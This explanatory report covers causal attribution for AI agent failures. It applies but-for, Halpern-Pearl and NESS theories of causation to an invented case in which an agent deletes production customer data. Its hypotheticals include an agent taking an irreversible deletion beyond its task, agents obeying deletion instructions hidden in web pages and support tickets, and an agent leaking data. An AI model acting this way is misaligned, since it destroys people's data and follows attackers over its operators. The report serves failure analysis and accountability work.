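# Assigning causal responsibility for AI agent failures among model, scaffold, guardrails and environment

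## What can fail in an agent, and what it means to cause a failure

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools over many steps. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs programs, and a customer-service system that looks up orders and issues refunds. Causal attribution for agents means finding out which part of the system or its surroundings caused a harm. The trained network may have selected a bad action, the code around it may have passed it incomplete information, a safeguard may have failed to act, or someone may have given the agent access it did not need. Usually more than one of these is true. Philosophers, lawyers, software engineers and accident investigators have all worked on such problems, but they do not all mean the same thing by "cause".

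Different parties want to know what caused a failure for different reasons. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents and robots, points out that an operator wants to know what to repair, an insurer what the loss should cost, a regulator who owes an explanation, and a vendor whether its own component was at fault.

### The parts of a deployed agent

The central part of an agent is the model, the trained network that chooses the next action. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when code runs it in a loop. The code gives the model a description of the task and the situation, the model's output names an action, a tool carries out the action, and the result becomes part of the input for the next choice. The record of one full run, from the first input to the last tool result, is called a trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*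 (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that trajectories on software tasks often run past 40 steps, and that a misreading at the first step can stay hidden until much later.

The scaffold is the code and prompts around the model. It assembles the model's input, calls the tools and passes back the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug, through no fault of the model, because it never receives all the error messages on the terminal. A guardrail is any check meant to stop a harmful action, such as a classifier, a permission limit or a human approval step. The environment is everything the agent acts on or learns from, including networks, data, other people's systems, and the credentials (passwords, access tokens) that open them.

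Companies divide the system differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists a model, a harness, tools and an environment, where "harness" covers the instructions and guardrails the model works under. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also includes the loop, the tools and the management of the model's context in the harness. The difference is harmless in a product description, but in an investigation "the harness failed" could mean that code dropped an error message or that nobody had installed an approval step, and different people may have been able to prevent each. Keeping scaffold and guardrails separate avoids that ambiguity.

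As for who those people are, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, sets out a chain of model developers, system providers, suppliers of tools, the organisation that deploys the agent, and end users. Laid over the parts of the agent, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Part | Who usually controls it | How it can contribute to a failure |
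|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer that trained it | It misreads an instruction or chooses a destructive action |
| Scaffold | The product maker, or a deploying organisation that builds its own | It leaves out information the model needed |
| Tools | Tool suppliers build them; the deploying organisation or the user connects them | They give more access than the task requires |
| Guardrails | The product maker builds them; the deploying organisation and the user often set them | A scanner misses a malicious instruction, or no approval step exists |
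| Environment | Infrastructure suppliers, the deploying organisation, outsiders | A web page carries hidden instructions, or a credential opens the wrong system |

The middle column is untidy because control overlaps. Users of Anthropic's desktop product can set each action to run freely, to wait for approval or not to run at all, so a customer may have switched off a guardrail that the product maker built. The infrastructure supplier decides how narrowly a customer can limit a credential, and the customer decides which credential to give the agent. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the revised framework also separates the duties of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers.

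This report uses an invented example from here on. A software company asks an agent to delete unused test storage. The model issues a call that deletes a storage volume. The credential it uses covers both the company's test systems and its live production systems, which hold customers' data. There is no step where a person must approve the deletion, and the customers' data are lost.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and remedy

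Arguments about such a case tend to conflate four questions: what caused the loss, who is responsible for it, who deserves blame, and what somebody should now fix.

The causes of a loss are the factors that made a difference to it. Who has to answer for the loss, which is the sense of responsibility that matters to courts and customers, also depends on roles, contracts and law. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates causal attribution, which agent caused an outcome, from principal attribution, on whose authority the agent acted. It also calls causal attribution trivial in a system with a single agent, but that is true only if the agent is treated as a single unit. Everyone involved in the deletion knows which agent did it, but they disagree about which of its parts caused it and whose part that was.

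People who agree on what caused a failure, such as the deleted volume, can still assign responsibility for it very differently. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts final responsibility on the end user, who chose to use the chain of services. IMDA holds that the organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the agent's owner, the user who triggered it, the deploying organisation and the model provider as candidates, but doesn't choose among them.

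Some recent proposals try to connect the two questions without merging them. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) would first break a harm down into the causal contributions of components, then map these onto the parties behind them. If the record lacks enough detail for the first step, the scheme identifies only the parties, so it can name responsible parties without a causal finding. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) asks for two diagnoses of every failure, one of which system property failed and one of which party must answer for it. It also rejects the idea that assigning more responsibility to one party leaves less for the others, since several parties may each be fully answerable.

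The word "responsibility" is ambiguous here. Theorists of causation also use "degree of responsibility" for a purely causal measure of how closely an outcome depends on one factor, and a bolt of lightning can have a high degree of responsibility in that sense.

Blame depends on what people knew, or should have known. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, in which one has live bullets, nine have blanks, and none knows who has which. Only the marksman with live bullets causes the prisoner's death, but because all ten fired with the same knowledge, each bears the same degree of blame on Halpern's measure, one tenth. A doctor whose drug kills a patient has also caused the death, but may escape blame if the doctor could not have known about the side effect. An infrastructure supplier could be in the same position if it had no way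 of knowing that customers would give such credentials to agents. Lay people can make these distinctions too. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated causality, blame and foreseeability separately for a user, an AI system and its developer.

A party can also be at fault without having caused the failure. Du and Chen borrow the four headings of negligence law (duty, breach, causation, harm) so that an audit can find that a party broke a rule but that the breach changed nothing. If the software company had neglected a duty to log the agent's tool calls, that would be a breach, but perfect logs would not have saved the volume.

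The best fix for a failure may not lie with the most blameworthy party, or even with the most conspicuous cause. Ezell and colleagues consider an agent that leaks private data after reading a web page with malicious text. The agent's maker can improve its input filtering, while someone else can block the agent from such sites. Their framework sorts causes by where they arise, partly to reveal such alternatives. When a factor fits two categories, they advise using whichever helps find an intervention. This is sensible for prevention but would be a poor rule for a court, since the ease of a repair does not establish who did wrong.

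### One event and a general tendency

A verdict on a past failure and a remedy for future runs depend on different kinds of causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "the drought caused the famine", which is about one drought and one famine, with "drowsy driving causes crashes", which is about drowsy driving in general. Philosophers call the first token or actual causation and the second type or general causation.

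With agents, it is easy to confuse a component's tendency to cause failures with its role in a particular failure, because a model's output is partly random. Suppose the model in the example issues an unwanted delete call in one run out of ten thousand. That rate might reasonably please a buyer comparing models, but the call may still have caused the data loss in this case. A bad general record doesn't settle a particular case either. Missing approval steps may well lead to data loss across the industry, even if this company lost its volume to a disk fault. Huo and colleagues note that a developer looking at one failed run may be unable to tell whether it reflects a real defect, an unlucky random draw, a condition in the environment or some interaction of these. Repeated runs can measure the tendency, but identifying the cause of the original failure also requires an argument about what would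 otherwise have happened on that occasion.

### Structural causal models

Such an argument requires a precise way to state what would have happened, and structural causal models provide one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, they are now the most popular framework for relating causes to counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different.

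A structural causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each giving its value in terms of others. The deletion needs four variables, and each takes the value 1 or 0:

- M = 1 if the model issues the delete call.
- S = 1 if the credential covers production.
- A = 1 if an approval gate is in place that would stop the call.
- L = 1 if the company loses data.

The loss requires the call, the broad credential and the absence of a gate:

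L = M and S and not A

As a formula, this is L = M × S × (1 − A). On the day of the loss, M = 1, S = 1 and A = 0, so L = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. This is the only one of the eight possible combinations of M, S and A that ends in a loss.

M, S and A also have equations, but these simply copy their values from background factors outside the causal model. Those factors are the AI model's training and the random draw behind its output, somebody's choice of credential, and a product design decision. Halpern puts all the uncertainty into the background factors, so once their values are set, the equations determine everything else.

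The equals sign works as it does in computer code, where the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. If an engineer restores the volume from a copy, L goes back to 0, but M stays at 1, because recovering the data does not undo the call that destroyed it.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the variables that depend on it change accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this formally as replacing the equation for that variable and leaving all the other equations unchanged. To work out what a gate would have done, we replace the equation for A with A = 1 and recompute. M and S keep their values, and L becomes 0.

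Installing a gate in the run under investigation is different from looking through past records for runs that had one. Suppose the company installs gates only on production systems. Runs with gates may then look more dangerous than runs without, because a gate in the records is good evidence that the credential covered production. Installing the gate would not change the credential.

Only the variables included in a causal model like this one can be identified as causes. In Halpern's example, a model of lung cancer that has no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause. The deletion can also be modeled in ways that leave out relevant variables. A critic of the AI model's developer could treat the credential and the missing gate as fixed background and write L = M. The developer could reply that AI models are known to make occasional bad calls, treat the call as background instead,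 and write L = S and not A. Each equation is correct given what it holds fixed, but each omits one party's contribution. Lawyers make a similar choice when they call the oxygen in a forest fire a condition and the lightning a cause. Halpern considers it a merit of the method that it makes such choices explicit, though the mathematics does not determine which choice is right.

### The but-for test

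The but-for test is the simplest way to identify causes using the model. Under this test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, the civil suits over injury and loss. The US Supreme Court applied it to employment discrimination in *Bostock* (2020). The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes the Court's description of the test, which is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

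For the deletion there are three things to change:

| Intervention | M | S | A | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The model does not issue the call | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The credential covers test systems only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An approval gate is in place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every change prevents the loss, so the call, the credential and the missing gate are all but-for causes. *Because of Bostock*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, draws the same lesson from the court's reasoning, that a single employment decision can have several but-for causes. Proving that the model caused the loss therefore does not refute the claim that the missing gate caused it. The missing gate enters the equation in the same way as the call, although some philosophers deny that an absence can cause anything.

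The test does not provide a ranking, because each intervention takes the loss from 1 to 0. Halpern's degree of responsibility also gives a tie, with the maximum value of 1 for all three, because the loss depends directly on each.

The test also does not identify whom to hold responsible. The equation leaves out what anyone ought to have done, and adding it would not obviously single out one of the three causes. IMDA advises organisations to give agents only the access a task needs, which counts against the credential. It also advises them to require human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, which counts against the missing gate. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations instead of assuming, and by that standard the call was a mistake too. To choose among the three, an investigator needs a further premise about whose job it was to prevent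 the failure.

The test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. If a second agent had been about to send the same delete call, the data would have been lost even without the first call, so the first call would fail the test even though it destroyed the data. And once one absence counts as a cause, it is unclear which others to exclude. There was no second reviewer, no delay on deletions and no engineer who happened to be watching the screen, and any of these might have prevented the loss.

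## The structural definition of an actual cause, with preemption and overdetermination

Suppose the software company sends two agents to clean up its storage instead of one. The first agent's delete call destroys the volume. The other agent makes the same call one second later and gets an error because the volume is already gone. The first call is not a but-for cause of the loss, because the second would have destroyed the data anyway. The second call is not a but-for cause either, because the data were already gone. The broad credential and the missing gate are still but-for causes, since a narrower credential or a gate would have stopped both agents. An investigator who relied on the but-for test would therefore report those two causes and leave out the call that destroyed the data.

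Philosophers call this preemption, meaning that one cause brings about the outcome before a sufficient backup can act. Here the backup was already under way, which makes it late preemption. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, observe that if two fires are advancing on a house and one burns it down before the other arrives, many juries would call the earlier fire the actual cause, even though the other would have burned it down anyway. In early preemption, the backup never starts. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses the example of a trainee assassin who shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee's nerve fails.

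### The three conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known repair of the but-for test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), and this last version is the simplest. A candidate X, which can be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

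1. X had the value in question, and the outcome happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables such that, if we change X while holding the variables in W at the values they actually had, the outcome does not happen.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The arrows mark interventions, x′ is the changed value of X, w stands for the actual values of W, and ¬φ means that the outcome φ does not happen. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

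The set W can be empty, in which case the second condition is the but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore an actual cause, so the call, the credential and the missing gate in the original one-agent deletion are all still causes. The definition also includes causes that the but-for test misses.

To apply it to the two agents, treat the credential and the missing gate as fixed background. Let A = 1 if the first agent issues the call (A no longer stands for the approval gate) and B = 1 if the second agent does. The obvious equation is

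L = A or B

A and B have the same role in this equation and the same value, so no definition that works from the equation and the values alone could pick out the first agent. Holding B at 1 while changing A leaves L at 1, and the reverse is true as well. The equation leaves out the fact that one call took effect and the other did not. Halpern and Pearl met the same difficulty in a standard philosophical example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. They solved it by adding variables for whose rock hits. The equivalent for the agents is to let TA = 1 if the first agent's call takes effect and TB = 1 if the second agent's does:

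- TA = A
- TB = B and not TA
- L = TA or TB

| Change | Held at its actual value | A | B | TA | TB | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First agent issues no call | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First agent issues no call | TB = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second agent issues no call | TB = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With TB held at 0, the loss depends on A, so the first agent's call is a cause. The second agent's call is not a cause, because it has no influence on TA, and TA = 1 is enough for the loss. L would therefore stay at 1 without the second call, whichever variables the investigator holds fixed. The second call is not part of a joint cause either, because A meets the conditions alone, so the pair of A and B is not minimal.

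Holding TB at 0 describes an odd world, in which the second agent issues a valid call against an intact volume and nothing happens. It is not a forecast of what would have happened without the first agent. Halpern allows it because people who say Suzy broke the bottle point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Holding TB at 0 keeps the corresponding fact about the agents fixed while A changes. An investigator needs evidence of this fact, such as a storage log that shows one successful deletion and one "not found" error. Without such a record, the investigator has only the coarse equation, in which the two agents look the same.

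Early preemption needs no extra variables. If the second agent is a backup that issues the call only when the first has not, the equations are B = not A and L = A or B. In the actual case, the first agent issues the call (A = 1) and the second does not (B = 0). If we hold B at 0 and change A to 0, the data survive, so the first agent's call is an actual cause of the loss.

### The versions of 2001 and 2005

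Under the 2001 version, an investigator could set the other variables to values they never had. To show that the first agent's call was a cause, the investigator could suppose that the second agent never issued one (B = 0), which makes the loss depend on A. But supposing that A = 0 makes the loss depend on B, so this step alone would also count the second agent's call as a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore also required that, with the candidate cause at its actual value and the supposed changes in place, the outcome still happen when any of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values. The second agent's call fails this condition because there is no loss when A = 0, B = 1 and TB is returned to its actual value of 0.

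Hopkins and Pearl then found a case that this condition failed to rule out. One person loads another's gun, but the gun's owner does not shoot. A third person loads and fires a different gun, and the prisoner dies. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death, because one can suppose that its owner had fired and the third person had not. The 2005 version therefore requires the outcome to still occur when only some of the supposed changes are made. If the third person's shot is removed but the gun's owner still does not fire, the prisoner lives, so loading the unused gun is no longer a cause. The software equivalent is an agent that writes a destructive script that nobody runs, while another agent deletes the volume directly.

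Halpern discusses a later counterexample in which a lamp has three switches, each with three positions, and lights when at least two switches match. In this case, two match and the third does not. Under both older versions of the definition, the third switch is a cause of the light, because the light would have depended on it if one of the matching switches had agreed with it instead. A scaffold that asks three AI models what to do and acts whenever two agree has the same structure, so the dissenting AI model would be a cause of the action it did not propose.

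The older versions of the definition give an even stranger result for elections. When candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory. They become causes if a third candidate is added, even if nobody votes for that candidate. This is because, if eight of A's voters had chosen the third candidate instead, one of B's voters could have produced a tie by switching to that candidate too.

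The 2015 version avoids these results by allowing the other variables only their actual values. The older versions' extra conditions become redundant, because holding variables at their actual values cannot by itself change what happened. The definition also becomes stricter. Halpern proved that anything that is a cause, or part of one, under the 2015 version is also a cause under the older two, but the reverse does not hold.

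### When two causes are each enough

In overdetermination, two or more factors are each enough for the outcome, and none preempts the others. Suppose two unconnected attackers each hide an instruction to delete the volume, one in a web page and one in a support ticket, and the agent reads both before it acts. If P is the instruction in the page and T is the one in the ticket, the equation is L = P or T, and both variables equal 1. Either instruction alone would have been enough, so the but-for test fails for each.

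Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each instruction is a cause, since the loss depends on P if we suppose T = 0, and on T if we suppose P = 0. The 2015 version rules out both suppositions because it lets us hold P and T only at their actual value of 1. Changing either instruction alone then doesn't prevent the loss, but changing both does, so the pair is a cause and each instruction is part of it. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense.

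This preserves a useful distinction. If the agent had needed both instructions to delete anything (L = P and T), each would have been a cause by itself, and filtering out either one would have saved the data. In the actual case, a filter that caught only the web page would not have saved the data. The older versions give the same verdict in both cases.

Quantities complicate matters. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Two agents whose combined traffic crashes a server would raise the same question. The answer depends on how much it takes:

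| Amount that kills the fish | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | A is a cause; B is one only if A could have dumped some intermediate amount | Only A is a cause |
| 50 kg | Each company is a cause | The two together are a cause, and each is part of it |

In the 80-kilogram case, Halpern notes, the law would typically treat B as a contributor, and it is unclear why that should depend on how much A could have dumped. The 2015 version has a similar weakness. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, considers a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the 2015 version, Jane is not part of a cause. But if the causal model allows Julie only one alternative, giving half a dose, Jane becomes part of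 a cause, because Bob would then survive only if both women had acted differently. Dyrkolbotn objects that the status of what Jane did should not depend on options that Julie never took. When an AI agent is involved, an investigator has to decide what its options were. Sending no traffic and sending half as much are both reasonable alternatives, and the choice between them can change the verdict on the other agent.

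### Causes as members of a sufficient set

The main rival to the Halpern-Pearl approach is a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The investigator looks for a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, then asks whether the set would still have been enough without the candidate. If not, the candidate is a cause, even if another sufficient set would have produced the outcome without it.

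This gives a simpler answer than the 2015 definition does for the two malicious instructions. The web page's instruction was sufficient by itself, and the empty set was not, so that instruction is a cause. The ticket's instruction is a cause for the same reason.

Halpern makes the common complaint that informal definitions of this kind leave it unclear what counts as "sufficient". Beckers answers it with structural equations. A set of conditions is directly sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's own equation guarantees that outcome, whatever values the other variables take. A cause can also work through a chain of such steps. In the two-agent case, A = 1 guarantees TA = 1, and TA = 1 guarantees L = 1, so a chain runs from the first agent's call to the loss. The chain from the second agent's call breaks at the first step because that call did not take effect.

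Formalized this way, Wright's test still gives one bad result. Suppose the first agent issues no call and the second destroys the volume. The test counts the first agent's inaction as a cause of the loss, because it ensured that TA = 0, which helped the second call take effect. Beckers therefore adds the counterfactual condition that the candidate cause must have an alternative that would not have led to the same outcome by the same route or by part of it. If the first agent had issued the call, the loss would have come about through TA, which was already on the route, so the agent's inaction no longer counts as a cause.

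The two traditions are closer than their defenders supposed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) constructs twelve definitions from different readings of "necessary" and "sufficient" and proves that Halpern's 2015 definition is equivalent to one of them, though the 2001 and 2005 versions match none. Halpern's 2015 definition differs from the one Beckers prefers mainly in how strong sufficiency has to be. For Halpern, a set of variables is sufficient if fixing their values produces the outcome in the actual circumstances, with all other variables left alone. Beckers requires the set to guarantee every step along some route to the outcome, whatever values the variables off that route take.

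The 2015 definition and the NESS approach give different results when an orchestrating agent has an obedient sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator decides to delete the volume, issues the call itself, and tells the sub-agent, which always obeys, to issue it too. The calls arrive together, and either alone would have deleted the volume. With O for the orchestrator's call, F for the sub-agent's call and L for the loss of the volume, the equations are F = O and L = O or F. Without the orchestrator's call, neither call would have gone out, so O is a but-for cause. Changing F alone would not prevent the loss, and the pair is not minimal because changing O alone would. Under the 2015 definition, the orchestrator's call is therefore the only cause, and the sub-agent's call is not even part of one. On the NESS approach, the sub-agent's call is a cause because it was enough by itself.

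This case is adapted from one by Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders obedient followers to join in a murder and all of them shoot at once. They call it "a morally intolerable result" that only the leader should count as a cause. The moral argument is weaker than it sounds, because Halpern's account allows blame without causation, as with the nine marksmen who fired blanks. The 2015 verdict also makes some practical sense, since fixing the orchestrator alone would have saved the data and fixing the sub-agent alone would not. But it is still hard to accept as an account of what destroyed the volume. The sub-agent's call did exactly what the malicious ticket did in the earlier example, and it stops counting as a cause only because of why the sub-agent issued it.

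The accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent writes a destructive script that nobody runs, and a scheduled job deletes the volume because nobody ran the script. Let K = 1 if the script exists, R = 1 if somebody runs it, and J = 1 if the job runs, so that J = not R and L = (K and R) or J. On the NESS approach the script is not a cause, because the job was enough and the script never ran. Under the 2005 version it is a cause, because the definition lets us suppose that somebody ran it. Under the 2015 version the script and the decision not to run it form a joint cause, since the data would have survived only if both had been different. Yet if the job had run on a fixed timetable, with no connection to the script, neither version would have counted the script as a cause. Beckers objects to this kind of inconsistency in cases with the same structure, and the objection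 seems right, because whether an unused script helped to destroy a volume should not depend on what started the job that destroyed it.

### Choosing the causal model

Several of these verdicts changed when the causal model changed, even though the events stayed the same. Adding TA and TB singled out one agent, and limiting Julie's options made Jane a contributor.

Halpern's variations on overdetermination show how far this dependence can go. An investigator could add three variables that record whether the deletion came about through the page's instruction alone, the ticket's alone, or both. In the actual run, only the "both" variable equals 1. If the investigator holds the other two at 0 and removes the page's instruction, the loss disappears. The same is true for the ticket's instruction, so each instruction is now a cause by itself, where before it was only part of one.

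The investigator could also add just one variable, Q, which equals 1 if the ticket's instruction triggers the deletion without the page's. The equations are then Q = T and not P, and L = P or Q. They give the same value of L as the original equation for every combination of P and T. But now the page's instruction is a cause, and the ticket's is neither a cause nor part of one, so the causal account no longer includes the ticket's author.

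Halpern defends this result on the grounds that including a variable like Q suggests that the modeler cares whether the page was responsible. Halpern and Pearl had earlier called the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", since it moves the argument to which model better represents the world. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives a fuller reply. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that once a modeler has picked the variables, the world determines the equations, because these describe the results of interventions that anyone can in principle check. The choice of variables is partly subjective. After a serious traffic accident, for example, an engineer may reasonably point to the design of the road, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to the pub near the highway, and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup.

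The choice of model is subjective but not arbitrary. A lawyer who claims that faulty brakes caused an accident has to be able to justify the model behind the claim, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a fair attack on it. Halpern and Hitchcock single out a model's stability and the interactions between the events its variables represent as grounds for such a debate. The coarse equation for the two agents is unstable because one additional fact from a storage log overturns its verdict, and anyone who defended the equation after seeing the log would be leaving out a clearly relevant fact.

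The model with Q is harder to dismiss, because no test that only adds or removes the two instructions could distinguish it from the original. But its equations have the same form as those for the two agents, where one call actually arrived first. Including Q therefore amounts to claiming that the page's instruction preempted the ticket's. If the trajectory shows that the agent had settled on the deletion before it opened the ticket, that claim is fair. If the agent read both instructions and then acted, nothing in the run supports treating them differently, and including Q would only favor the ticket's author. So the choice of variables often hides a factual question about the order of events, which may be answerable.

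Agreeing on the variables does not remove all of the difficulty, because people can judge two stories differently even when their equations have the same form. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that causality must involve more than structural equations, and adds a theory of what is normal. This addition matters most when the candidate cause is an absence.

### Agents that might have acted differently

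The definitions so far treat the random draw behind an AI model's output as another background factor. This works for draws that took place, but *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2014) points out that it fails for draws that never happened. If something had stopped Suzy from throwing, there would be no fact about how accurate her throw would have been. Likewise, if a backup agent never ran, there may be no fact about whether it would have issued the delete call.

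They relax the but-for test so that an outcome depends on an event if, without the event, there would have been some chance of a different outcome. In their version of the bottle example, Suzy's throws succeed with probability 0.9 and Billy's with probability 0.8. Suppose that a backup agent, once started, would delete the volume with probability 0.8. If the first agent had issued no call, the data would have survived with probability 0.2, so the loss depends on that call and the relaxed test identifies it as a cause. If the backup is certain to succeed, or has already acted, the test again misses the first agent's call. One of the definitions they compare handles late preemption by disregarding any process that took effect only after the outcome, which rules out the second agent's delete call without using TA and TB.

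*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) instead builds chance into the equations, so an equation can give a set of possible values rather than a single one. For example, M might equal 0 or 1 when an AI model receives a certain prompt. If the AI model received that prompt in the actual run and issued the call, its output for that prompt stays as it was, while all the possible outputs remain open for any other prompt.

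*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses this to define actual causes. The investigator may simplify the causal model by cutting a link between two variables, so that the later one can take any value the link might have given it. A factor is a cause if, in some permissible simplification, changing it might have changed the outcome. In the two-agent case, cutting the link from TB to L makes the loss certain if the first agent's call takes effect and only possible otherwise. Without the first call the data might have survived, so that call is a cause. The cut also removes the only route from the second agent to the loss, so the second call is not a cause.

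For language models, however, "might" is probably too weak a condition. Nearly any change to a prompt alters the probabilities of what comes next. If the causal model includes a link from the wording of the prompt to the output, then a harmless detail such as an extra blank line becomes a cause of the delete call, because with a different prompt the AI model might have done something else. An investigator would want to know whether the blank line raised the chance of the call from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,999 or to 1 in 2. That requires adding probabilities to the causal models, an extension Beckers describes as far from finished.

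Researchers also disagree about what the counterfactuals should mean. Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals concern situations that differ from the actual one only in making the supposition true, and argues that a different definition is needed to keep the predictive power of causal statements. Both definitions may be useful for agents. A verdict on a past run should keep what actually happened in it, whereas a forecast about a repaired agent should let every random draw vary again. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes that most work on actual causation assumes determinism, and doubts that Beckers's models can express everything that matters when actions change a situation step by step. This doubt applies directly to agents, because a trajectory is a sequence of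 actions. The paper favors the situation calculus, a logic designed for reasoning about actions.

Even when the causal model involves no chance, applying the definition takes a lot of computation. To show that a factor is not a cause, an investigator has to rule out every set of variables that they could hold fixed. With 40 other variables, there are 2^40 such sets, or about a trillion. Shortcuts exist for particular cases, but Halpern proved that the general problem is NP-complete even for a single candidate, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every causal model.

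Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, try to account for chance while keeping the computation feasible. Their example is a bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit scores. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. Changing only her credit would not have helped, nor would changing only her gender, because the bank would then have checked her credit. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan. Halpern's method therefore correctly identifies her gender as the cause.

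Their own method keeps this step but samples many sets of variables and many alternative values, rather than searching for one set that reveals the dependence. It simulates what would have happened in each case and averages the results into a score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the factor is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. Sampling can still miss a dependence that shows up only in rare sets, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as checking every set. The method also needs a probabilistic causal model that can simulate the alternatives. For an agent, that model would have to predict how the AI model would have responded to inputs it never received and how other people's systems would have responded to actions the agent never took.

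## Omissions: when a missing check counts as a cause

In the deletion example, the missing approval gate is a but-for cause of the loss. But so is the absence of any other safeguard that would have stopped the call, such as a rule at the infrastructure supplier against deleting volumes that hold customer records. If all of these absences count as causes, an investigator can keep adding to the list by thinking of more safeguards that would have prevented the loss.

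Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a plant that nobody waters. In a case from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, a flower dies because neither the gardener, whose job it is to water it, nor the Queen does so. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) represents the case as a structural causal model with an equation in which the flower lives if G (the gardener waters it) or Q (the Queen does) equals 1. Both equal 0, and changing either to 1 saves the flower, so both omissions are but-for causes. Yet only the gardener's neglect seems to have caused the death. The equation cannot explain this difference, because G and Q have the same role in it.

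### Whether absences cause anything

Beebee (2004) avoids the long list by denying that absences cause anything. On this view, causation is a relation between events, and a failure to water a plant is the absence of an event.

Beebee's main argument is that people use norms to decide which absences count as causes, and that what causes what cannot depend on norms. In one example, Flora waters her neighbor's orchids as a favor, then stops, and they die. People call Flora's omission a cause but not the other neighbors' omissions, though the orchids would have lived if any neighbor had watered them. The only difference is that Flora broke a habit. In other cases the difference is a moral duty (an owner ignores a dog's eye infection), a legal duty (a park ranger fails to inspect a tree that then falls), or what somebody ought to have known (a drug maker gives no warning of a side effect). If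 causation depended on such norms, two people with different standards of foresight would disagree about what caused a patient's illness, and no fact would settle the disagreement. Habits have a similar problem, because if Flora always gives up her favors after a month, it is unclear whether stopping on day 30 is normal.

Someone who holds that absences can be causes could drop the norms and count an absence only when the missing event could easily have happened. Flora was close to watering the orchids, and the other neighbors were not. Beebee objects that nobody can say how close is close enough, and that the worst offenders would not count as causes. A drug company that never checks for side effects was never close to issuing a warning, so its negligence would have no effects. The same would be true of a software maker that had never considered approval gates, while a competitor that dropped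 one the week before release would count as a cause of the losses that followed.

Beebee accepts that absences can explain events. On an account Beebee takes from the philosopher David Lewis, explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, including what that history did not contain. On this view, "the company lost its data because there was no gate" is true, even though "the missing gate caused the loss" is false. It is equally true that the flower died because the Queen did not water it, but that explanation is useless to someone who wants to know whom to blame.

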